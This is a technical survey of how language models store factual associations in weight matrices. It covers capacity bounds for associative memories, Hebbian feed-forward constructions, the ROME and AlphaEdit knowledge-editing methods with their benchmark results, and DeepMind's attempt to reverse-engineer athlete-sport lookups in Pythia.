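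For *d* = 1,000, the formulas give about 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best matrix. These are limits for very large *d*, and real matrices of moderate size store somewhat more. Using a simplified model, Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the critical *d*² should be corrected to *N*(2 ln *N* − 3 ln ln *N*), which would raise the 46,000 to about 67,000. In simulations with seven values of *d*, the fitted coefficient of ln ln *N* was −2.97, close to the predicted −3.

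In the other paper, *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the constant through a simplified problem in which every key has a separate list of wrong candidates. They first calculated the capacity with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually accurate but not rigorous, and later proved the result for the simplified problem.

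Their analysis also explains how the best matrix outperforms the plain sum. In the plain sum, the scores of the right values vary widely, so some are far higher than necessary while others are too low. The best matrix puts nearly all of them just above the strongest wrong candidate's score. A matrix limited to half the full rank can still store about 92% as many pairs as a full-rank one, although the proof that it cannot store more covers only the simplified problem.

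Giorlandino and colleagues also predict the singular values of the best full-rank matrix when it stores as many associations as it can, and simulations agree closely. The predicted distribution is the same as that of a square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. One therefore could not tell from the singular values of a full memory that it stores anything, let alone which pairs.

A matrix can hold more pairs if the right value only has to rank near the top. Barnfield and colleagues require only that the right value's score exceed the average of the top fraction *r* of wrong scores. This removes the logarithm, so the number of pairs can grow in proportion to *d*². For *d* = 1,000, their formula gives about 123,000 pairs when *r* is 1% and 246,000 when *r* is 10%, with a vanishing share of keys failing. Such a memory could be useful inside a model, where later layers can narrow the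 choice. But an investigator who queried it would get a shortlist of more than a thousand candidates, even when *r* is 1%.

### Why one neuron per fact is inefficient

A feed-forward layer with *m* neurons has about 2*md* weights. If each neuron stored one fact, the layer would hold *m* facts and use about 2*d* weights for each. With *d* = 1,000, each fact would take up about 2,000 weights, though recording a choice among, say, 100,000 possible answers takes only about 17 bits.

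Nichani and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer can store a number of facts nearly proportional to *md*. In their construction, the neurons' input vectors are random, and every output vector is a weighted sum of all *N* values. The weights come from a polynomial of the match between the neuron's input vector and each key. When the neurons' outputs add up, the layer returns approximately

$$\sum_{j}(k_j\cdot x)^p\,v_j$$

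for an input *x* and a chosen power *p*. The power suppresses crosstalk, because an overlap of 0.1 between keys becomes 0.001 when *p* is 3. Every neuron takes part in every fact, so no neuron's output vector represents a single value. When the researchers trained small layers to store pairs, the largest number that they retrieved with at least 99% accuracy followed the predicted growth.

No design can do much better, because recording which of *M* answers belongs to each of *N* keys takes *N* log₂ *M* bits. Nichani and colleagues prove that a model with fewer bits must make errors on average. By the same count, the best matrix stores about 0.72 bits per entry at the critical size, and the plain sum stores about 0.18.

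Trained language models also seem to store facts efficiently. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, cite three empirical studies that found that the number of stored facts grows with model size as fast as the theoretical limit allows, so the number of bits per parameter stays roughly constant. If each fact had its own neuron, that number would fall as models grow, because a wider residual stream gives each neuron more parameters but no more to store. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use this mismatch to argue against accounts that place facts in individual neurons. The argument is strong for a model close to its capacity, but some neurons could still be dedicated to common entities, as the specialised neurons in Qwen2.5-7B suggest.

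The facts need not be stored in the feed-forward layer. Nichani and colleagues studied prompts that contain a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital" among irrelevant tokens. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer perfectly if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. Their trained models could make up for fewer weights of one kind with more of the other, as long as attention kept enough to find the two relevant tokens. In the version that uses only attention, "France" adds the vectors for every answer about France, and "capital" adds the vectors for all capitals. Paris scores highest because only it receives both contributions. The weights link Paris with "France" and with "capital", but they contain no separate association for "the capital of France".

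### Building a layer from a list of facts

Garcia and colleagues give a simpler recipe that reaches the optimal rate of growth. It starts with a gated layer without the nonlinear function *f*, in which neuron *r* has the input vector $a_r$ and the gate vector $g_r$:

$$\phi_r(x)=(a_r\cdot x)(g_r\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{FF}(x)=B\,\phi(x)$$

The input and gate vectors are random. The output matrix *B* is a sum of outer products, with the neurons' activations in place of the original keys:

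$$B=\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

This is Kohonen's memory, which the paper calls a Hebbian memory, except that the layer first maps each key to *m* activations. Given an input *x*, the layer returns each stored value in proportion to $K(k_i,x)=\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)$, the similarity between the stored key and the input. With random input and gate vectors, this similarity is approximately the square of $k_i\cdot x$.

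To find out how safely the layer retrieves a value, the paper uses the margin, the score of the right value minus the score of a wrong one. For key *i* and wrong value *j*, it is

$$\gamma_{ij}=\underbrace{(v_i-v_j)\cdot v_i\,K(k_i,k_i)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i}(v_i-v_j)\cdot v_t\,K(k_t,k_i)}_{\text{crosstalk}}$$

We can check this on the two overlapping keys for France and Japan. With ordinary inner products as the similarity, the signal for Paris against Tokyo is 1 and the crosstalk is −0.28. The margin is therefore 0.72, which matches the difference between the earlier scores of 2.28 and 1.56. Squaring the similarity shrinks the crosstalk to −0.08 and raises the margin to 0.92.

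For *F* facts with random keys and values that favour no direction, Garcia and colleagues prove that the smallest margin in the layer is at least

$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where *C* is a constant. This has the same form as the result for a single matrix, with *md* in place of *d*². The layer stores all its facts as long as the margin stays positive, so the number of weights it needs grows in proportion to *F* log *F*. In simulations, the measured margins followed the predicted curve closely.

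Keys and values in a language model are not random in this way. Countries may have similar keys, and capitals may have similar values. The paper extends the bound with three penalties that increase the crosstalk:

- The first penalty grows when the keys crowd together, so that a query also activates other facts.
- The second grows when the values crowd together, which makes wrong answers harder to tell from the right one.
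- The third grows when the two kinds of crowding coincide, so that a query for France activates mainly the facts whose values resemble Paris.

The required number of weights rises with the square of the product of these penalties, so doubling any one penalty quadruples that number. It also rises when the signal is weak. The researchers tested the bound by pushing 128 keys, their values, or both towards a common direction. In all three cases, the bound accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the smallest margin.

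Some of this loss of capacity comes from the storage rule rather than the data. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that stretching Gaussian keys or values along some directions does not change the capacity of the best matrix, because the matrix can undo the stretching. Dugan and colleagues, whose paper is an earlier version of the work on Hebbian layers, found that rescaling crowded values before storing them could make a constructed layer up to 32 times smaller.

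Dugan and colleagues also show that the best output for retrieving a value need not resemble the value. Suppose two values are the vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). If the layer outputs (1, 0), the first value scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the model picks the wrong one. If it outputs (−1, 0), the scores are −1 and −2, and the model picks the first. Their measure of how well a set of values can be told apart assumes the best possible output for each value. It predicted the size of both constructed and trained layers much better than the overlap between the values did. Anyone inspecting a layer therefore has to score its output the way the model does, because looking for the most similar vector in the codebook can give a different answer.

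A layer inside a transformer also receives inexact keys, because attention mixes in some of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues tested this by inserting layers that stored 2,048 facts into a small transformer, whose attention had to find a key among irrelevant tokens. Given exact keys, a layer returned every value once its smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer became accurate only when that margin was well above zero. Storing more facts reduces the margin, so a layer can hold facts that the rest of the model cannot reliably retrieve.

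The construction shows how a layer can store facts efficiently, but trained layers probably use a different arrangement. Even the paper's best version, which fits the input and gate vectors to the data, needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained on the same facts by gradient descent. The construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as that best version.

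### Changing facts by replacing the layer

If one layer holds all the facts, we can change some of them by replacing it with a new layer built from a corrected list. Garcia and colleagues tried this with a one-layer transformer that completed sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". They trained a feed-forward layer to store the list of books and authors, then trained the rest of the transformer around this fixed layer, along with a small component for the sentences' wording. To edit the facts, they trained a new layer on the revised list and inserted it without adjusting anything else.

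With 10% of the facts changed, replacement achieved an editing score of 0.999 out of 1. The score combines how well the model gives the new answers, gives them when the question is reworded, and keeps the unchanged answers. AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that modify an existing layer, scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on the other words in the sentences rose by only 2%. A layer built with the Hebbian recipe scored above 0.98. Dugan and colleagues had reported a similar advantage for replacement in the earlier version.

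The test was much easier than editing an ordinary language model because the researchers had the complete list of facts, and each title and author was a single token. They also removed the connections that normally carry information around the attention and feed-forward layers, so the model had to get its facts from the layer they meant to replace. The experiment passes the causal check, because the chosen facts changed and almost nothing else did. It doesn't show how to find the facts in a layer somebody else trained, since the researchers wrote the list themselves.

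### Any set of inputs can look like the stored keys

One result in *MLPs are Hebbians* seems to offer a way to do that. It says that any feed-forward layer of the form $B\phi(x)$, including a trained one, is exactly a Hebbian memory of its stored examples after a correction known as whitening. Let $x_1,\dots,x_F$ be the examples and $y_i=B\phi(x_i)$ the layer's outputs for them. The correction uses the matrix

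$$\Sigma=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

which records how the neurons' activations vary together over the examples. If this matrix has an inverse, the corrected memory is

$$H(z)=\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)$$

and it gives the same output as the layer for every input *z*. To see why, replace each $y_i$ with $B\phi(x_i)$:

$$H(z)=B\left(\frac1F\sum_{i=1}^{F}\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}\right)\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)=B\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)=B\phi(z)$$

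The sum in brackets is Σ, so it cancels with its inverse. This calculation doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about the examples. The identity would hold exactly even for random vectors or unrelated sentences, provided that there are at least as many inputs as neurons and the activations vary enough for Σ to have an inverse. We infer this from the algebra, as the paper states the theorem only for stored examples.

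We therefore cannot use the identity to tell which pairs a layer stores. It lets us write the layer as a memory of any inputs we choose, just as the columns of the France and Japan matrix formed a valid set of pairs even though none of them was the vector for a city. To identify the pairs that training stored, we would need more information, such as a list of likely keys or evidence from the training data. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account by Garcia, Liu and colleagues of their work, leaves open whether anyone can extract knowledge directly from the feed-forward layers of pretrained language models.

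## Can one association be located in a weight matrix and changed?

Researchers can try to change a single fact inside an ordinary model's layer, even without the complete list of facts that Garcia and colleagues had. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) largely to test causally whether the layer works as an associative memory.

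They treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as Kohonen's memory. The key is the list of activations of all the layer's neurons, and the value is the layer's whole output. Each stored pair is therefore spread over many neurons, whereas the earlier approach treated each neuron as a separate pair.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector from the first run, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

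They repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. When they restored only feed-forward outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

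Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring it in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model produce the answer, so the effect of these layers depends on later feed-forward computation. Holding the attention outputs in their noisy state had no similar effect. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

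### Writing a new pair into the matrix

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. To obtain the key $k_*$, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the neurons' activations at the last token. Since these texts stop at the subject, the key represents the Space Needle but not the relation "is located in".

ROME finds the value $v_*$ by optimisation, searching for a layer output at that token that makes the model answer "Paris" after a variety of random openings. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because the same key also retrieves whatever else the layer supplies about the Space Needle. The resulting vector makes the later layers produce "Paris", but it is not a codebook vector for Paris and need not be interpretable.

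ROME then changes the matrix *W* to

$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $Wk_*$ is the layer's present output for the key, so $v_*-Wk_*$ is the change we want in that output. The matrix $C=\sum_j k_jk_j^{\top}$, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, is the uncentred covariance of the keys (computed without subtracting the mean). It has the same form as the matrix Σ used for whitening. The denominator is a number that makes the new matrix return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$. The change to the matrix is one outer product, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

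The inverse covariance is there to protect the other keys. Any vector *u* with $u\cdot k_*=1$ would insert the new value if we added $(v_*-Wk_*)u^{\top}$ to the matrix. For another key $k_j$, the output would then change by $u\cdot k_j$ times the intended change. To keep the total disturbance small, we minimise

$$\sum_j (u\cdot k_j)^2 = u^{\top}Cu$$

and the solution is $C^{-1}k_*$ divided by the denominator above. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the directions that many keys share, so the edit relies on what distinguishes this subject from others. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, describe the result as the "unskewed" direction of the key.

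For the overlapping keys of France, (0.6, 0.8), and Japan, (−0.6, 0.8), the formula gives *u* = (0.83, 0.63), which is orthogonal to Japan's key. Replacing Paris with Lyon then leaves Tokyo unchanged, whereas the simple edit passed 28% of the change on to Japan. But if the matrix also stores Italy, with the key (1, 0), no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to both Japan's key and Italy's. Compared with the simple edit, the best *u* lowers the share of the change passed to Italy from 60% to 49% but raises Japan's share from 28% to 41%. The sum of the squared shares falls only from 0.44 to 0.41. Using the covariance therefore reduces the total disturbance but does not protect every key, and it helps less as keys crowd together.

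Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rephrasings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is correct and should stay. The results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL were:

| Method | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Neighbours keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
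| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. ROME usually made the new answer much more probable than the old one, by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 points on rephrasings. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME succeeded in 99.9% of cases, and the neighbour score fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

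After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's landmark. Similarly, Kohonen's matrix retrieves a value from its key but stores no separate pair for the reverse.

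### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME's results agreed with the tracing on average over many facts, because edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, then editing layer 6 should work best for facts that tracing assigns to layer 6. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. Tracing assigned many facts to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 could still change them.

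The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME leaves little variation to explain, since its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and tasks, including fine-tuning and erasing or strengthening the original fact, where its location ought to matter more. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Tracing is also less precise than it sounds, because in practice researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once.

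Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough output from one layer can override what the others have contributed. ROME's optimisation makes this likely because it searches for $v_*$ while all the other layers run as usual, so it can find an output that outweighs the old answer wherever that answer comes from. The result also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable.

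A successful edit still shows that the matrix can hold a new value under a subject's key, that the key retrieves this value in contexts that weren't used for the edit, and that later layers use it to answer. This supports treating the matrix as a linear associative memory. The edit doesn't show that the matrix previously held "Seattle" under that key, or that "Seattle" is gone from the rest of the model. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing measures where the model carries information about a fact as it runs, but they treat where to change the answer as a separate question.

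An inserted pair is also far easier to find than a learned one. If we have the matrix from before the edit, subtracting it from the edited matrix leaves a single outer product, which we can factorise to get the change in value and the vector $C^{-1}k_*$, up to scale. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the mark left by the rank-one update to identify the edited layer, and the edited weights to identify the relation. Subtraction can't isolate a pair learned in training, because there is no earlier matrix that lacks only that pair.

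### How much the keys in real models overlap

The estimates of crosstalk for random keys apply to a language model only if its keys overlap as little as random vectors do. In *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) measured the angles between keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. Keys for randomly selected tokens were close to orthogonal, so crosstalk between them should be small, but keys for the subject tokens used to recall facts, which are the ones an editor needs, were much further from orthogonal.

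These are angles between the raw keys, and they matter most when somebody queries the matrix or edits it without a correction. For ROME, the relevant overlap includes the inverse covariance. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive it from the update formula. When we edit the fact with key $k_i$, the share of the change that reaches key $k_j$ is

$$p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}$$

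This quantity was 0.41 for Japan in the three-country example. It equals 1 when the two keys are the same and 0 when they are orthogonal after whitening, which rescales the keys so that their spread is equal in every direction.

Hu and colleagues computed this share for every pairing of 128 CounterFact subjects, in all layers of 11 models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model. The distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most subjects barely affect one another while a few pairs overlap strongly. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, unlike those between raw keys. ROME's correction thus removes much of the overlap that the raw angles suggest.

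Some of the remaining overlaps are nearly total. In the first layer of four models, the share for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. An edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. The share for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute such cases to closely related knowledge, but a simpler reason may be that the names in each pair end in the same letters. The key comes from the last token of the name, and in the first layer, attention has had little chance to mix in the earlier tokens. Nobody would normally edit a fact in that layer, but strong overlaps also occur deeper in the models.

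Overlap appears to decrease with model size. In plots by Hu and colleagues, the overlaps are more concentrated around zero in larger models. Their chosen measure, the kurtosis of the overlaps, also tended to rise with size in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, which they read as weaker superposition. The kurtosis is weaker evidence than the plots because it describes only the shape of a distribution and would stay the same if every overlap doubled.

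Layer width explains part of this trend. For a typical key in a layer with *m* neurons, the formula implies that the average of $p^2$ over the keys used to compute *C* is 1/*m*, whatever those keys are. With 10,000 neurons, the usual overlap is about 0.01, as it is for random vectors, and it shrinks as layers get wider. But random vectors would produce a bell curve. The long tails come from pairs of subjects with unusually similar keys, which a wider layer does not necessarily separate.

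### When edits accumulate

A single edit can overlap slightly with thousands of other facts and do no visible harm. The disturbances add up when an editor changes one fact after another. Hu and colleagues show that after *n* ROME edits, the output for an original fact with key $k_j$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the new value for edit *i* and $W_{i-1}$ is the matrix just before it. For a fact that was itself edited, the sum includes only later edits, so the earliest edits suffer the most interference. It would be zero for every fact only if all the whitened keys were orthogonal.

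With overlaps of 0.01 and changes of equal size in random directions, it would take about 10,000 edits for the interference to grow as large as one intended change. Real edits fail much sooner. Hu and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once across several layers, severely damage a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. The strongly overlapping pairs probably contribute, and the changes may also share directions instead of cancelling out. Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason for the failure. They prove that overlap causes interference, but they didn't test how much of the observed damage it accounts for.

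Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, respond by restricting where an edit may go. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia that the edit should preserve. ROME and MEMIT penalise changes to the outputs for these keys but accept some change in return for a successful edit. AlphaEdit allows only changes in the null space of $K_0$, the set of directions orthogonal to all the preserved keys. If *P* is the matrix that projects onto these directions, then $PK_0=0$, and for any change Δ

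$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly as they were. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit fits the new values while penalising large changes and changes to facts it has already edited. The solution is

$$\Delta P = R\,K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the new batch of edits, *R* the differences between the new values and the present outputs, $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits, and *I* is the identity matrix.

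The guarantee is exact only if such directions exist. In the two-dimensional example, protecting Japan leaves one direction free, which is enough to edit France, but protecting Italy as well leaves none, so France could not be edited. A real layer has far fewer than 100,000 neurons, so 100,000 keys will normally point at least slightly in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore also treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. Preserved facts can change a little as a result, and the guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample.

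The AlphaEdit paper tested each method on 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. In GPT-2 XL, ROME reached only 54.6%, although its single edits had succeeded every time. Because the measure compares only two answers, a model with ruined probabilities would still score about 50%. AlphaEdit also kept Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks near their original level up to 3,000 edits. But the share of neighbouring prompts that kept the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the edits still affected facts they should have left alone.

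Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates after 2,000 edits with the original code, then continued to 10,000. The share of edits for which the new answer beat the old one was:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
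| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

All four models were close to chance at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up, which is plausible because every edit must fit into the same limited set of directions. GPT-J's recovery after another 5,000 edits is hard to reconcile with this, since more edits should not repair the damage. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation, so the exact point of failure is uncertain. The general decline in Llama 3 8B is better supported because it also appears on other tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to distinguish unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

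AlphaEdit also worked better in some newer models than in others. After 2,000 edits, it succeeded in 99.8% of cases in Qwen2.5 3B, and the neighbour score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. It succeeded in just 45.3% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, possibly because that model rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the inserted value. The score for Phi-3 was 48.9%, but the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 46.4% of cases, so the test may not have worked for that model.

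The success rates in the original three models were still excellent after 2,000 edits, but the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates the text. Correcting it brought the unedited models' consistency scores closer to the published values, but the edited models' scores stayed low. They could not determine whether the remaining problem was in the software or in the edited weights.

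## Are facts stored as separate pairs at all?

A successful edit does not show whether training stored the old fact as a key-value pair. A learned fact could be spread over several layers, with no single key and value of its own. *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is one of the most detailed attempts to find out.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

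The team studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. From a larger list, they kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Athletes suited the study because the model usually has to combine the parts of a name to recall the sport. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so neither name alone is enough to retrieve basketball.

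The researchers first looked for where the model extracts the sport. A few attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, take it from the last token of the athlete's name. The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the unembedding vectors of the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When applied to earlier layers, the same classifier was already about 90% accurate by layer 6.

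Next, they removed whatever the lookup did not need. Removing the text before the name made little difference, and neither did replacing the outputs of the attention layers from layer 2 onwards (counting from 0) with averages. With both simplifications, the classifier reached 85% accuracy at layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more layers. For two-token names, they could also reduce the first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining five feed-forward layers turned this sum into a vector containing the sport, with 86% accuracy.

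This is a favourable case for inspection because the team knew all the keys and values and which layers linked them. They only had to find out how the weights made the link.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons detect whole names. A neuron could add 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero, so that it is active only when both names are present. Several athletes could share a neuron, and that neuron would add all the model's stored facts about them to the residual stream. The Google DeepMind team called this single-step detokenization and tested three of its predictions.

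If each neuron works directly from the name, the five layers should not depend on one another's output. To test this, the researchers cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the missing input came from layer 2. This result alone is not decisive, because later layers might depend only on a fixed change that layer 2 makes to every name.

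The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team removed the neurons one at a time and measured the effect on each of nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could produce correctly. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and a year in which he played at the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

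The third test asked whether the neurons that promote the sport combine the two names themselves. For a neuron with activation *a*, the researchers calculated

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan})-a(\text{Michael Smith})-a(\text{Keith Jordan})+a(\text{Keith Smith})$$

using averages over many other names. The result is zero if the neuron just adds up a contribution from each name, and positive if it responds specially to the combination. In the median neuron, only about 23% of this excess arose in the neuron's own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had combined the names. The team cautions that this experiment involved many subjective choices, but all three results count against the hypothesis.

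The other hypothesis starts from a problem with adding name vectors. Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's match with a sum of two vectors is the sum of its matches with each, so

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan})+a(\text{Tim Duncan})=a(\text{Michael Duncan})+a(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must therefore also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The early layers could solve this by scrambling each name into a vector nearly orthogonal to those of all other names, including names that share a token with it. Later layers would then match the scrambled vectors to stored athletes, a process the team called "hash and lookup". The scrambled vectors would make good keys for an associative memory because they would cause little crosstalk.

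Some of the evidence fits. On a scale from 0% (the names satisfy the equation above) to 100% (no trace of it), most feed-forward outputs scored 60–70%. The residual stream's score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

But if the early layers only scrambled names, they would contain no readable information about sport. The team trained classifiers on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the unseen names improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, rather than staying at chance and then jumping. The layers also produced larger outputs for athletes the model had learned about than for unfamiliar combinations of the same names, whereas a pure scrambler would produce outputs of similar size for both.

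The team did find one neuron, in layer 5, that behaves like part of a lookup. If we pick a baseball player and another athlete at random, the neuron responds more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its effect is to amplify information that earlier layers already supplied, and it also responds to "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia pages. The neuron is linked to a whole sport, so it doesn't hold a pair for any one player.

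These results are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which early layers scramble names and also add some information about sport, but this version is hard to test. In one experiment, the researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. The baseball neuron still separated the players with a score of about 60%, where chance is 50%. This seemed to show that the neuron used information specific to each athlete, but the researchers later realised that noise in the other vectors could have kept them from fully removing a direction that all baseball players share.

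### Why the team stopped looking

The lead author wrote that the team had "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of its goal, which was to reverse-engineer the five layers. The team argued that memorised facts have little structure to find. Knowing that George Brett played baseball does not help anyone work out that Tim Duncan played basketball. A network that learns a rule must compute intermediate steps, which a researcher can look for in its activations, but memorising arbitrary facts requires no meaningful intermediate steps. Nothing in training favours a readable arrangement of those facts over the many others that fit. Even with all the data available, the team found small networks that had memorised random labels for pairs of integers no easier to interpret.

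The failure doesn't prove that a readable list is absent. With three possible sports, the 1,500 facts amount to about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have some 260 million weights. Most of what these layers store is unrelated to sport, so facts about sport reveal little about how the weights are organised. The team acknowledges that 1,500 facts were few for layers with about 10,000 neurons each.

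They advised studying the vector that the early layers produce, without trying to explain how those layers compute it. They compare this vector to an embedding for the whole name, and linear classifiers can extract attributes such as the sport from it. Neel Nanda, who led the project, later described the results as fairly negative and took them as a reason to pursue other methods, such as transcoders. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward layer with a wider one whose neurons are meant to be easier to interpret.

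### Eight names in six neurons

A toy network can show how a lookup works when no neuron belongs to a single name. In this example, the network receives a first name and a surname and has to classify whether together they name one of eight athletes. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, such as 000 for Babe Ruth, 001 for Peyton Manning and 111 for Michael Jordan. Each digit position has two neurons, one for the four athletes with a 0 there and one for the four with a 1. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to any of its four athletes and 1 if the surname does, then subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero.

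The network accepts a name if the six activations add up to more than 2.5. "Peyton Manning" activates the three neurons for 001, so the total is 3. "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two neurons for the digits that 001 and 000 share, and "Babe Jordan" activates none. Because any two codes differ in at least one digit, a wrong combination never totals more than 2. Doubling the number of athletes adds two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12.

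None of these neurons stores a particular pair, because each responds to any combination of its four first names and four surnames. But we can list the pairs from the weights by matching each first name with the surname connected to the same three neurons. The associations follow a scheme for sharing neurons, so anyone who knows the scheme can recover them.

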